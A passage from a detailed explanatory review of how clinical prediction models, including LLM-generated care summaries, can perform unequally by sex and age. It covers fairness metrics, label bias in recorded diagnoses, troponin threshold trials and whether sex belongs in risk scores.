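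Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences by gender, but Gemma's did. Gemma's summaries mentioned physical and mental health problems more often for men, described men's conditions more directly, and played down women's needs more often. Their tone was also more negative for men. Someone looking only at tone scores might conclude that Gemma's summaries disadvantaged men, but in a needs assessment, a frank description of a person's problems could help them get care.

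Rickman also checked three programs for scoring tone and excluded one because it gave different scores to the original male and female texts, which were identical apart from gender. Llama 3 itself cleaned the texts and changed the gender, so it could have made unwanted edits. To guard against this, Rickman kept only pairs with the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each sentence, not counting gendered words.

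Nobody allocated care based on these summaries, so the study shows a risk of unequal care but not that anyone received less care. Google has also released newer versions of Gemma. The more lasting result is likely to be that two models of similar size and age differed, because it means a council can compare models before choosing one.

In the 2025 review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, 15 of 16 studies that tested for gender bias found it. But the review covers tasks as different as writing recommendation letters and interpreting images, and published studies may overstate how common gaps are, as they may for risk scores. A hospital therefore cannot use the count to judge whether a particular model misses more women than men.

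### Removing gendered words

If a model uses words that reveal a patient's sex, a developer can try deleting them. Minot and colleagues ranked the words in MIMIC-III by how much they contributed to the difference between notes about women and men. The top 268 words accounted for 10% of that difference. Deleting them reduced the score for guessing a patient's gender from above 0.9 to about 0.2, though longer training might have raised it again somewhat, as it did with the smaller collection.

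Predictions of illness changed much less. For atrial fibrillation in men, the score was 0.48 before and after the first round of deletions. For six of the ten most common conditions, the researchers could remove words accounting for about 80% of the difference before performance clearly worsened. But the score for urinary tract infection was only 0.23 at the start, and heavy deletion removed all of the model's predictive power for that condition. Women made up 61% of the patients with that diagnosis, so some of the deleted words probably carried useful medical information.

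After deletion, a model can predict atrial fibrillation as well as before and still miss more women than men, because the errors may come from the symptoms themselves or from how clinicians recorded them. To find out whether deletion narrowed the gap, a developer would have to compare the true and false positive rates for each sex before and after.

Zhang and colleagues made that comparison with a different method, adversarial debiasing. While their model learned from the notes, they trained a second network to predict the patient's gender from the model's internal representation of the text, and penalised the model whenever the second network succeeded. The number of tasks with a significant gap in recall fell from 13 to 9, but the number with a significant gap in specificity stayed at 20. A new classifier could still predict gender from the model's representations with an AUROC of 0.87,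 compared with 0.92 before debiasing.

They also doubt that removing all information about gender from the representation would be desirable. The model would then flag equal shares of women and men, which is demographic parity. For urinary tract infections, that would mean missing more infected women, raising more false alarms among men, or both.

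## When does a gap mean that the model is at fault?

A model is at fault for a gap between two groups if a better model could have avoided it. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that often no model could. They consider the best possible predictor, which gives each patient the true risk among people with the same inputs. Even with unlimited data from a representative population, this predictor would generally perform better for one group than the other when the groups differ. A missed diagnosis does the same harm whatever caused the gap, but the cause determines which remedy could work.

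### Four ways in which groups can differ

Two groups may differ only in how common the risk factors are. In the earlier cohort, for example, a score of 20% meant the same risk at any age but was far more common among older patients. The true positive rates were 86% for older patients and 31% for younger ones, even though no model could have improved on these scores with the same inputs. Including age as an input would change nothing, because it adds no information beyond the risk factors.

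Groups may also differ in how strongly a risk factor affects disease risk. Suppose half of women and half of men smoke, and non-smokers of both sexes have a 4% risk. Smoking raises the risk to 12% in women and 8% in men. The best model without sex as an input gives every smoker 10%, which is too low for women and too high for men. With sex as an input, it gives the correct 12% and 8%. A clinic that treats patients with a predicted risk of 10% or more would then treat the women who smoke and none of the men, so the true positive rate would be 75% in women and zero in men.

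A disease may look the same in both groups but be more common in one. In the first section's example, a model flagged 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy in each sex, although 10% of the women and 20% of the men had the disease. Suppose those flags came from a single test result. A model that isn't given the patient's sex assigns a 59% risk to everyone with a positive result. Its error rates are the same for both sexes, but the real risk after a positive result is 47% for women and 67% for men. Adding sex to the model makes its risks accurate, but a 50% threshold then flags the men with a positive result and none of the women.

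Finally, the disease may be equally common in both groups but present differently. Suppose 10% of the women and men who come to an emergency department with certain symptoms are having a heart attack. Chest pressure occurs in 80% of the men's heart attacks, 60% of the women's, and 20% of the other patients of either sex. The best model based on sex and chest pressure gives accurate risks of 31% for men with chest pressure and 25% for women with it. At a 10% risk threshold, it still misses the heart attacks without chest pressure, which are 40% of the women's and 20% of the men's. More data of the same kind would not help, though a new predictor such as a blood test might. Because a disease that presents differently may be harder to predict in some groups, *No Fair Lunch* (2023) warns against treating a performance gap alone as a measure of bias.

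The table gives the properties that Pfohl and colleagues derive for the best possible predictor in each case. "No" means that the property is not guaranteed, although it could hold by coincidence.

| How the groups differ | Calibrated in each group, without group as an input | Equal error rates, without group as an input | Calibrated in each group, with group as an input | Equal error rates, with group as an input |
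|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors (covariate shift) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| How risk factors lead to disease (outcome shift) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Disease frequency (label shift) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the disease presents (presentation shift) | No | No | Yes | No |

The best possible predictor that uses a patient's group as an input is always calibrated within each group, but its error rates may still differ between groups. Poor calibration in one group is therefore a much better sign of a fault in the model than unequal error rates.

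This argument assumes that the data represent the patients on whom a clinic will use the model. If patients entered the dataset because of their risk factors or their group, the best predictor that uses group as an input still gives correct risks outside the dataset. If they entered partly because they had the disease, its risks will be wrong outside the dataset, and by different amounts for women and men if that selection also differed by sex. For example, a hospital might record mild heart attacks in men but only severe ones in women, and nothing in its own data would reveal the problem.

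### Forecasts and diagnoses

Which of the four cases applies depends partly on whether the model is prognostic or diagnostic. A prognostic model forecasts an illness, usually from causes such as smoking, while a diagnostic model detects one, usually from effects such as a fever. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) considers the same model in clinics with different mixes of patients, which is mathematically the same problem as comparing groups. A good prognostic model should stay calibrated while its AUROC changes, and a good diagnostic model should keep its AUROC while its calibration changes.

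van Amsterdam tested half of this prediction on published heart models, comparing each model's original AUROC with its AUROC in later studies. The variance of the relative change was 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (interval 3.4 to 15.1). But only 16 of the 1,170 later studies concerned diagnostic models, and the data included no measures of calibration. Many diagnostic models also use age, which is a cause of disease and not an effect of it, so they fit neither type exactly.

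For a prognostic score, a lower AUROC in one group is weak evidence of a fault. This is particularly true for older patients, who are harder to rank because they are close in age. A difference in calibration between groups needs investigating. If a diagnostic model doesn't include sex as an input, a difference in calibration between the sexes may only mean that the disease is more common in one of them. This is still a fault worth fixing, because recalibration could correct it.

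### Reweight the population, then compare

Pfohl and colleagues propose a way to test whether a difference in patients explains a gap. The analyst first chooses what to hold constant, such as the risk factors, then weights every patient in the whole dataset by the estimated probability that someone with that patient's risk factors belongs to the group in question. This gives the whole population the group's mix of risk factors. Finally, the analyst calculates the performance measure in the weighted population and subtracts it from the group's own result.

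In the cohort of 1,000 older and 1,000 younger patients, 700 people scored 20%. Of these, 100 were younger, so each of the 700 gets a weight of 1/7. The other 1,300 people scored 5%, and 900 of them were younger, so each of the 1,300 gets a weight of 9/13. The weighted cohort contains 100 people who scored 20% and 900 who scored 5%, just like the younger group. Weighting lowers the cohort's true positive rate from 68.3% to 30.8%, which is the younger group's rate, so the difference in risk factors explains the whole gap.

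Suppose that 8% of younger patients with a score of 5% actually fall ill. The younger group's true positive rate is then 21.7%, and the weighted population's is 23.9%. This gap of 2 points looks small partly because the younger patients also belong to the population used for comparison. If the analyst reweights only the older patients to resemble the younger ones, the older patients' rate is 30.8% and the gap is 9 points. Pfohl and colleagues describe this version too, but warn that it can give a few patients enormous weights when the groups have little in common.

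If the model does not use age and a difference remains that chance cannot explain, people with the same inputs have different risks at different ages. The inputs may affect older and younger people differently, or the model may lack an important predictor. If the model uses age, the analyst should hold the risk score constant instead. A remaining difference then means that the same score corresponds to different risks in the two groups.

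The method can also miss a badly fitted model, as Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model gives a score of 8% to everyone whose real risk is 20%, and so underestimates risk by an average of 7.2 percentage points among older patients and 1.2 among younger ones. When the analyst reweights the population to resemble older patients, its average error is also 7.2 points. No difference remains, so the bad predictions appear to result from older patients' risk factors. Comparing patients with the same score doesn't expose the problem either, because those who score 8% have a real risk of 20% in both groups. An ordinary calibration plot for each group would show the error.

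Reweighting is also uninformative when the inputs almost identify the group. Clinical notes usually reveal a patient's sex, so a model that uses them can behave as if sex were an input. Holding the words of the notes constant would attribute almost any gap between women and men to differences in the notes, because few notes about men resemble notes about women.

Pfohl and colleagues confirmed their results on simulated data and then applied the method to US census records, where nobody knows the true causes of a gap. They did not test it on patients. In the census records, holding the inputs constant explained more of the racial differences in predicting income than in predicting public health insurance.

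### Rebalancing chest X-rays

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tried a similar idea on medical images. They resampled the test set so that racial groups were equally large and had similar ages and disease frequencies. One of the model's outputs was "no finding", and a false positive for that output means that the model classified an abnormal X-ray as clear. In the original CheXpert test set, this happened to 23% of Black patients with an abnormality and 20% of white ones. In the rebalanced set, it was 20% for both. The model also detected fluid around the lungs less often in Black patients than in white ones (71% against 77%). Rebalancing hardly changed this gap (72% against 78%), so patient mix is a poor explanation for it, though a good one for the gap in false positives.

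Rebalancing by race also changed the comparison by sex. The true positive rate for "no finding" went from 79% in both sexes to 78% in women and 82% in men. The original mix of patients may have hidden a real difference, but rebalancing repeats patients from the smaller racial groups, which can magnify chance differences.

A similar dispute about age followed a study which found that chest X-ray models wrongly called young patients' X-rays clear more often, and treated this as underdiagnosis by the models. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that clear X-rays are more common among the young. Depending on race, 7% to 9% of women over 40 in CheXpert had no finding, compared with 14% to 21% of younger women. A model that can infer age from an X-ray would therefore clear more young patients, both correctly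 and wrongly, if it used one threshold for everybody. Bernhardt and colleagues did not conclude that the models were fair, because the recorded diagnoses could also be biased.

### How few patients a rate can rest on

A reader should check that a gap is real before looking for its cause. A true positive rate depends only on the patients who have the outcome, and even a fairly large group may have very few of them. In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) used 4,400 hospital stays to test a model that predicts death in intensive care. They divided the stays into 30 groups by ethnicity, gender and type of insurance, and half the groups had five deaths or fewer.

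One group consisted of 106 Black women whose insurance was neither Medicare nor Medicaid. Five died, and the model had flagged two of them, a true positive rate of 40%. The Wilson interval is suitable for such small numbers. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of deaths and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For p = 0.4 and n = 5, the centre is (0.4 + 0.384)/1.768 = 0.443 and the margin is 0.576/1.768 = 0.326. The interval therefore runs from 12% to 77%, so the model might miss most deaths in this group or detect most of them.

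Among 680 white women with Medicare, the model detected 61 of 86 deaths, or 71% (interval 61% to 79%). White men with Medicare had the most deaths of any group, and the model detected 79 of 101, or 78%. Even between these two groups, the 7-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points. To measure a rate near 70% to within 5 points, an analyst needs about 320 patients with the outcome. If 5% of a group has the outcome, the group must include about 6,500 people.

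Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, an audit tool for clinical models, suggest reporting the smallest gap that a test could reliably detect. They calculate it as

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7/n),

where n is the number of patients with the outcome in the smallest group. A real gap of this size would give a significant result about 80% of the time. They tried the tool on invented patients with 16 diseases, and measured each gap as the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates.

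| Characteristic | Patients with the outcome in the smallest group | Average gap | Smallest detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 149 | 0.034 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |
| Age | 30 | 0.113 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

The test could easily have missed an age gap of 11 points, or even one of 25, yet auditors who reported only significance would call the model fair by both sex and age. By the same formula, detecting a gap of 0.034 would take about 2,850 patients with the outcome in the smaller group. The patients are invented, so the gaps are not evidence about real models, but the arithmetic applies to any audit.

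### Searching many subgroups

The more groups an analyst compares, the larger the biggest gap tends to be by chance. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of detecting each case in all 30 groups, and each group has five patients with the outcome. On average, the model would detect all five cases in about five groups and no more than two in about five others. The analyst would find gaps of 60 points or more, even though the model is equally likely to detect a case in every group.

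Al Noman and colleagues contrast the 40% rate above with the 94% rate among Black women with Medicare, for whom the model detected 17 of 18 deaths. A test of these two groups alone gives a p-value of about 0.02, but this overstates the evidence for a difference because the researchers chose the pair after seeing the results, from the 435 possible pairs among 30 groups. They do warn that the 40% figure is imprecise.

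Comparing groups defined by more than one trait, such as sex and age, can still reveal problems that are hidden when groups are compared by one trait at a time. Earlier examples were the ECG model's poor ranking of young Black women and CHARGE-AF's low sensitivity in women aged 65 to 74. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) reports that the rate at which a chest X-ray model missed disease varied more between groups defined by several traits than between groups defined by one.

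The true positive rate for all women is an average of the rates for the groups of women within it, so the widest gap among combined groups, such as Black women, is always at least as large as the gap between women and men. A larger gap is therefore not surprising in itself. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) used a toolkit called Fairlogue to audit a model that predicts stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. The gap in true positive rates was 1.8 points by race, 3.2 by gender and 9.4 across the four combinations of the two. The test group of 2,383 patients had 353 strokes, with perhaps 50 in Black women and 50 in Black men, so the rate for each of those groups would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

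Souligne and Subbian also estimated the gaps that would appear if group membership were random, and most of the observed gaps were no larger. The same was true for a model that predicts bleeding in people taking certain antidepressants. Of the 3,970 participants who took citalopram, one of these drugs, only 43 were Asian, and about two of them would have had a bleed at the overall rate. The audit gives little reason to suspect either model, but it could not have ruled out a serious problem in the smallest groups.

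Neher and Wolfson use an algorithm to find the groups instead of listing them in advance. Their "unfairness tree" considers one characteristic at a time, such as age. If patients under 60 account for 30% of the deaths but only 20% of the predicted deaths, the model assigns them too small a share of the risk. The algorithm finds the age cutoff at which the two shares differ most. It then shuffles the outcomes and predictions among patients 500 times to see how large a difference chance would produce. With 17 characteristics, the algorithm splits the patients into two groups only if the p-value is below 0.05/17, or about 0.003. It then repeats the search within each group.

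In simulations with 1,000 patients and a perfectly calibrated model, the algorithm made a false split 4.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%. It identified the characteristics responsible in 92% of datasets with large errors but in only 6% of those with small errors. It compares only shares of deaths, so it would not detect a model that underestimated everyone's risk by half.

Neher and Wolfson applied the method to six models of death within 30 days of a heart attack, using data from 30,510 patients who had received one of two clot-dissolving drugs in a trial in the early 1990s. An effective treatment prevents some of the predicted deaths, which can make an accurate model appear to overestimate risk. The researchers therefore estimated what would have happened if everyone had received the same drug. Age, female sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure repeatedly defined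 groups with unequal performance. Most of the groups combined three or more characteristics.

The researchers searched for groups in 60% of the patients and checked them in a separate 20%, where many of the patterns reappeared. The results were more stable when the researchers excluded groups of fewer than 50 patients. They still call the gap sizes exploratory, because an algorithm that searches for the largest differences tends to exaggerate them.

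To check sex and age together, it may be enough to compare a few groups named in advance, such as women and men above and below 65. The Fairlogue audit left out age, and none of KAISEN's combined groups used sex or age. The emergency-admission study had about 31,000 admissions in its test data. If these were split fairly evenly among the four groups, the study could measure each group's true positive rate to within about 1 percentage point. With a similar split, JoRisk's margin would be about 7 points, because about 468 patients in its test group developed the disease.

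### How to read a reported gap

1. Count the patients with the outcome in the smaller group and calculate an interval for the gap. If the interval includes both zero and a difference that would matter to patients, the result is inconclusive. If the researchers searched many groups, look for confirmation in other patients.
2. Compare predicted and observed risk separately in each group. Ask whether treatment lowered the observed risk and whether doctors recorded the outcome equally well in both groups.
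3. If the risks are accurate in both groups and only the error rates differ, the likely cause is how risk is distributed. The argument is then about the treatment threshold.
4. If the model ranks one group less accurately, check whether its members are more alike. Then see whether more data or better predictors narrow the gap. More data on women did not do so for GRACE.
5. If the risks are wrong in one group, hold the risk factors constant. If the difference disappears, the model is probably wrong about a kind of patient who is more common in that group, and correcting it would help similar patients in every group. If the difference remains, sex or age carries information that the model lacks or uses badly.

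## What if the recorded diagnosis is itself biased?

Calibration and error rates both compare a model's output with recorded outcomes, so a model can do well on both and still fail a group whose illness doctors often miss. Suppose 200 of 1,000 women in the same risk band have a disease, but doctors diagnose only 140 of them. A model that gives each of the 1,000 women a risk of 14% looks perfectly calibrated, although their real risk is 20%. A clinic with a treatment threshold of 15% would treat none of them, and recalibrating the model to the same records would not change that.

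If diagnoses are missing or wrong in the records more often for one group than for another, the data have label bias. The "label" is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict.

Equal error rates can be just as misleading. Suppose a clinic uses a model on 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and 200 of each have the disease. Doctors diagnose all the sick men but only 140 of the sick women. The model flags 112 of the 140 diagnosed women but only 24 of the 60 whose disease the doctors missed, perhaps because the unusual symptoms that misled the doctors also cause the model to miss cases.

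| | Women, according to the records | Women, in reality | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 140 | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 112 | 136 | 160 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 68% | 80% |
| Do not have it | 860 | 800 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged | 86 | 62 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 7.8% | 10% |

Measured against the recorded diagnoses, the model satisfies equalised odds exactly, but it misses 32% of the women who are actually sick and 20% of the sick men. The 24 undiagnosed women it correctly flags count as false alarms, so a developer who tried to reduce false alarms would be training the model to miss these women.

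### Which errors in the records do the most damage

If doctors never diagnose the disease in healthy people, the recorded risk is the true risk multiplied by the share of cases that doctors diagnose. When that share is 70% for all women, the model still ranks women correctly, and dividing each score by 0.7 gives the true risk.

Bias in the recorded diagnosis is harder to correct when the chance of being diagnosed depends on symptoms. Suppose women with and without chest pressure both have a true risk of 20%, but doctors diagnose 90% of the cases with chest pressure and 40% of those without. A well-fitted model gives the two groups risks of 18% and 8%, so it ranks women with the same true risk differently. More records of the same kind would only improve its predictions of who gets diagnosed, not who has the condition. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) suggests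 that label bias has had less attention because researchers often assume that errors in the records are random.

An analyst cannot tell from the records alone whether diagnoses are biased. If 14% of women and 20% of men have a recorded diagnosis, women may be healthier or doctors may miss more of their cases, and the data would look the same either way. Pfohl and colleagues, citing a causal analysis by Mhasawade and colleagues among other work, argue more generally that an analyst cannot detect such errors without knowing how the bias arises. That knowledge requires evidence about how doctors test and diagnose people.

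### Evidence that testing and treatment differ

Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2026), in *Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders*, reviewed 41 studies of how health systems treat women and men. They found a significant difference in 33 of the 38 studies that relied only on past medical records, and in 25 of the 29 that adjusted for other factors. They searched for terms such as "sexism" and "gender bias", which probably favoured papers that had found a difference.

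The differences in testing matter most for label bias, because a disease that nobody looks for is unlikely to be recorded. In one of the studies, women's odds of having coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, were 34% lower than men's. In another, women's odds were 39% lower among patients with a major heart attack, but the difference was not significant for other heart attacks. A Swedish study found that women waited longer than men between the first symptoms of a heart attack and a diagnostic ECG.

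Women sometimes fared as well as men or better. They were more likely to receive treatment for dementia, and two studies found no difference in diabetes care. The review is inconsistent on diabetes screening in overweight children. Its text reports that obese boys were more likely than obese girls to be tested, but its table shows the opposite. Veenhuizen and O'Malley say they cannot tell how much the differences reflect inequity, patients' own choices or sound medical judgment.

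There is less evidence on age. The review cites earlier work finding that Britain's National Health Service gives recommended heart treatments less often to older people than to younger ones. Undertreatment does not prove underdiagnosis, and some tests may overdiagnose older people. Levels of troponin, the blood marker of heart damage, depend strongly on age, but the usual diagnostic limit comes from a healthy reference population. An old person may therefore exceed it without having had a heart attack.

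### An attempt to repair the label: troponin

Laboratories set the troponin limit at the level that only 1% of healthy people exceed. For a widely used test, the limit is 34 ng/L in men and 16 ng/L in women. If a hospital uses one limit for everybody, a woman's troponin has to rise further above her normal range before she counts as having heart damage.

Shah, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women*, examined the effect of separate troponin limits for women and men among 1,126 patients at a British heart centre. The share diagnosed with a heart attack rose from 11% to 22% among women and from 19% to 21% among men, according to *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin*. If the additional diagnoses were right, the older method had missed half of the women's heart attacks.

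The High-STEACS trial then tested the change in practice with 48,282 patients with a suspected heart attack at ten Scottish hospitals between 2013 and 2016. Each hospital switched, at a randomly chosen time, from an older test with a single limit to a more sensitive one with separate limits for women and men. The laboratories ran both tests throughout but showed doctors only one result, so the researchers knew whom each test would have identified. Lee, Ferry and colleagues (2019) analysed the results by sex in *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome*. "Heart injury" here means troponin above the limit, whatever the cause.

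| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Heart injury by the old test | 3,521 (16%) | 5,068 (20%) |
| Heart injury by the new test and limits | 4,991 (22%) | 5,369 (21%) |
| Additional patients | 1,470 | 301 |
| Stent or bypass, before and after the switch | 10%, 15% | 26%, 34% |
| New statin, before and after | 11%, 16% | 22%, 26% |
| Heart attack or cardiovascular death within a year, before and after | 18%, 17% | 18%, 15% |
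| Adjusted hazard ratio for that outcome | 1.11 (0.92 to 1.33) | 0.85 (0.71 to 1.01) |

The new test and limits identified nearly five times as many additional women as men. An expert panel could settle the diagnosis for 1,270 of these women, and only 32% of them had had a classic heart attack, in which a clot forms on a damaged artery wall. These cases still raised the number of classic heart attacks diagnosed in women by 25%, compared with 4% in men (the paper prints 6%, but its own counts give 4%).

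After the switch, doctors treated more women than before, but still far fewer women than men. Differences in the illnesses women and men had explain only part of this gap. Even among patients with a classic heart attack, 35% of women and 57% of men had a stent or bypass.

Women's outcomes did not improve within a year either. The comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit, because the old test would already have identified 71% of the women in it. In *Implementation of a high sensitivity cardiac troponin I assay*, Lee, Doudesis and colleagues (2023) later focused on the 1,771 patients whom only the new test identified, 83% of them women. Of those treated before the switch, 63% had a heart attack or died within five years, compared with 54% of those treated after it (adjusted hazard ratio 0.82, interval 0.72 to 0.94).

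This result is encouraging, but care may have improved for other reasons in the meantime, since the rate also fell, from 57% to 51%, among patients whom the old test would have identified anyway. The improvement was clearest in patients whose heart damage was not caused by a lack of blood supply, and uncertain in those with a classic heart attack (0.92, interval 0.83 to 1.01). Perhaps abnormal results helped mainly by leading doctors to find other heart disease.

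### How much did the separate limits add?

High-STEACS changed the test and the limits at the same time. Of the 1,470 additional women, 569 had a troponin level above 26 ng/L, the new test's single limit for both sexes, so the new test would have identified them without a separate limit for women. The other 901 had levels between 16 and 26 ng/L. Within a year, 13.4% of these 901 had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease, almost the same as the 13.0% among the 569. The lower limit therefore seems to have identified women at real risk, whether or not "heart attack" was the right diagnosis.

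Bima (2025), however, recommends a single limit for both sexes in *Clinical implications of sex-specific upper reference limits for high-sensitivity cardiac troponin I*. Separate limits changed the diagnosis of only 27 patients (0.4%) in this international study, with 12 women gaining a diagnosis of heart attack and 15 men losing one. The single limit was already about equally accurate in both sexes, and separate limits introduced a disparity. These results differ less from those of High-STEACS than they appear to, because the 901 women in High-STEACS had heart injury and only some of them had a heart attack. In SWEDEHEART, a Swedish study of 12,489 patients, separate limits had no clear effect on cardiovascular outcomes (0.91, interval 0.80 to 1.03).

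The international heart societies endorsed separate troponin limits for women and men in August 2026. *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)* (Mills, Newby and colleagues, 2026) requires troponin above the limit for the patient's sex, along with other evidence such as symptoms or ECG changes, for a clinical diagnosis of a sudden heart attack. The dispute is therefore hard to settle by measuring each limit's accuracy, because the diagnosis used to check the limit already depends on it. Trials that follow patients' outcomes avoid this problem. The BC Centre for Improved Cardiovascular Health's *Hs-cTn* trial, known as CODE-MI, is testing a lower limit for women and has stopped recruiting. Herlev Hospital's *A study of population and sex specific troponin cutoffs* is still enrolling patients in Denmark, where hospitals use one limit for both sexes.

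The new definition also changes which causes count. The old "type 1" category included only heart attacks caused by a clot on a diseased artery wall. Tears, spasms and travelling clots in the coronary arteries belonged to type 2, although some of these causes are more common in women, as the World Heart Federation's *A new definition of heart attack* (2026) explains. Heart attacks from any of these causes now count as "primary". Training a model on type 1 heart attacks would have meant labelling women with these other causes as negative cases, even if every doctor had applied the definition correctly. The one-year outcome in High-STEACS also left out later heart attacks from these causes unless the patient died.

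### Predicting the wrong thing

Accurate records can still mislead if they measure something other than what clinicians care about. In the best-known case, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined a US algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Black patients tended to incur lower costs than equally ill white patients, so they had to be sicker to qualify. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) calls this "label choice bias" because the disparity came from the decision to predict costs.

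Even if the algorithm had forecast every bill correctly, it could still have chosen the wrong patients. If one patient receives $10,000 of care and an equally ill one receives $7,000 because she has trouble getting appointments, an accurate cost forecast puts the second patient lower on the list. A score trained on the cost of heart care would probably underestimate women's needs in the same way, because women have fewer stents and bypasses than men even after the same kind of heart attack.

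### Predictions that make themselves true

Death is harder to misrecord than a heart attack, but whether a patient dies also depends on treatment. In one study that Veenhuizen and O'Malley reviewed, emergency teams were less likely to stop resuscitation for women in cardiac arrest than for men, and more of the women survived to reach hospital. A model trained on such records would predict worse survival for men, even if part of the difference came from the decisions to stop resuscitation.

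Using the model can then make the problem worse. Suppose 100 older patients arrive in intensive care with the same illness, and 50% would die with full treatment and 90% with limited treatment. Doctors limit treatment for 60 of them, of whom 54 die, and fully treat the other 40, of whom 20 die. The model therefore predicts a 74% risk of death for older patients, which is perfectly calibrated. Younger patients all get full treatment, and 20 of 100 die.

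Now suppose the hospital limits treatment for anyone with a predicted risk above 70%. All 100 older patients get limited treatment and 90 of them die, 16 more than before. But the AUROC for both age groups together rises from 0.77 to 0.85, because age now separates those who die from those who survive more clearly. Calibration worsens at first, because the model predicted only 74 deaths among the older patients. If the developer retrains the model on the new records, it will give older patients a risk of 90% and appear calibrated again.

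This is a self-fulfilling prediction, because the model's forecast leads to the decision that makes it come true. To decide whether to limit treatment, the doctor needs to know the risk with full treatment, which is 50%. Estimating that risk requires data on comparable patients who received full treatment, but doctors may have given it mainly to the healthiest. If they no longer give it to any older patients, new records won't contain the data needed for the estimate.

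### Better labels, or honest uncertainty

Experts can review each patient's file and decide on the diagnosis themselves, which is called adjudication. In High-STEACS, two doctors independently reviewed every patient with heart injury, and a third settled disagreements. In 11.6% of cases, the first two disagreed about whether the patient had a classic heart attack, and in 21.7% they disagreed about the exact diagnosis. For another 12% of patients, the files contained too little information to decide.

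Adjudicators also depend on the tests other doctors ordered. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may have underdiagnosed classic heart attacks in women, because women had angiography about half as often as men. The panel reviewed only patients above the troponin limit and could not find cases below it, so the choice of limit affects even expert labels. *Application of the Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction in Clinical Practice* compared recorded and adjudicated diagnoses in Scotland and Sweden, selecting Scottish patients with separate limits for women and men and Swedish patients with a single limit. Testing a random sample of people without a diagnosis would be a better check, if the test is safe enough to give to people who may not need it.

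Another approach is to check the model against an outcome that doctors' diagnoses influence less. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) compared the output of a model that decides whether an X-ray is clear with health-record measures such as length of hospital stay. If patients in two groups have equally clear X-rays but one group stays longer, the original labels may be biased. This check assumes that equally healthy patients in both groups stay equally long. High-STEACS gives a reason to doubt that. When doctors began to see the more sensitive troponin result, the median stay of patients identified only by that test rose from 21 to 51 hours, although their hearts were no worse than those of earlier patients with similar results. Length of stay therefore depended partly on which test results the doctors saw.

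Later heart attacks and deaths are usually a better check, and they supported the lower troponin limit for women. But they also depend on treatment and can take years to accumulate.

When nobody can obtain better labels, an analyst can calculate how wrong the existing ones would have to be to change the conclusion. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) develops this kind of sensitivity analysis for fairness measures. For example, the true risk of the 1,000 women with a score of 14% exceeds the 15% treatment threshold if doctors miss more than about 7% of cases among them. A doctor who knows the disease may be able to judge whether a miss rate that high is likely.

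The range is wider for error rates because the analyst also doesn't know how many of the undiagnosed cases the model flagged. In the table at the start of this section, the model's true positive rate for women could be from 56%, if it flagged none of the 60 undiagnosed women, to 86%, if it flagged them all. The men's rate is 80%, so the analyst can't tell from the records which sex the model serves better. If doctors missed only 5% of the women's cases, the range would narrow to 76% to 81%.

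## Should sex and age enter the score or the treatment threshold?

As the earlier smoking example showed, a model that leaves out sex gives scores that are too high for one sex and too low for the other if their risks differ at the same inputs. Let x stand for the other inputs and w(x) for the share of women among people with those inputs. The best possible sex-blind score is a weighted average:

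r(x) = w(x) × r_women(x) + (1 − w(x)) × r_men(x).

PREVENT gives the 65-year-old woman in the first section a ten-year risk of 4.4% and a man with identical measurements 6.1%. If half the people with those measurements are women, a sex-blind formula would give both about 5.3%. Her doctor would start a statin, although her own risk is below the 5% threshold. At 62, the man's risk is about 5.0% and the woman's 3.6%. The sex-blind formula would give both 4.3%, and he would not get a statin. Leaving out age would cause much larger errors, because PREVENT gives the same woman a risk of only about 1% at 45.

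Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) measured this effect for ethnicity in *Designing equitable algorithms*. They used a US health survey of about 18,000 adults to estimate diabetes risk from age and body mass index, with and without race and ethnicity. Earlier research suggested that screening helps people whose risk is above 1.5%. The model without race and ethnicity gave a slim 30-year-old Asian patient a risk of 1.15%, but close to 2% of such patients had diabetes. It gave a slim 40-year-old white patient a risk of 1.9%, when the real figure was 1.3%. If this model had been used to decide whom to screen, nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit would have gone unscreened, and about 9% of white patients for whom the drawbacks outweighed the benefit would have been screened.

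The arithmetic is the same for sex, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues mention that gender-blind scores used by US courts overestimate women's risk of reoffending. They also accept that using race in medicine may encourage a belief in inherent racial differences, and that some people may consider this worse than the errors. Such social objections apply less easily to sex, because few people dispute that women's and men's bodies differ in ways that affect disease.

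Leaving out a trait can still improve a model if the recorded outcome is biased. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts healthcare costs as a substitute for need. Demographic inputs then mostly add information about access to care, so removing them gives a better estimate of need.

### Extra points for women who need a liver

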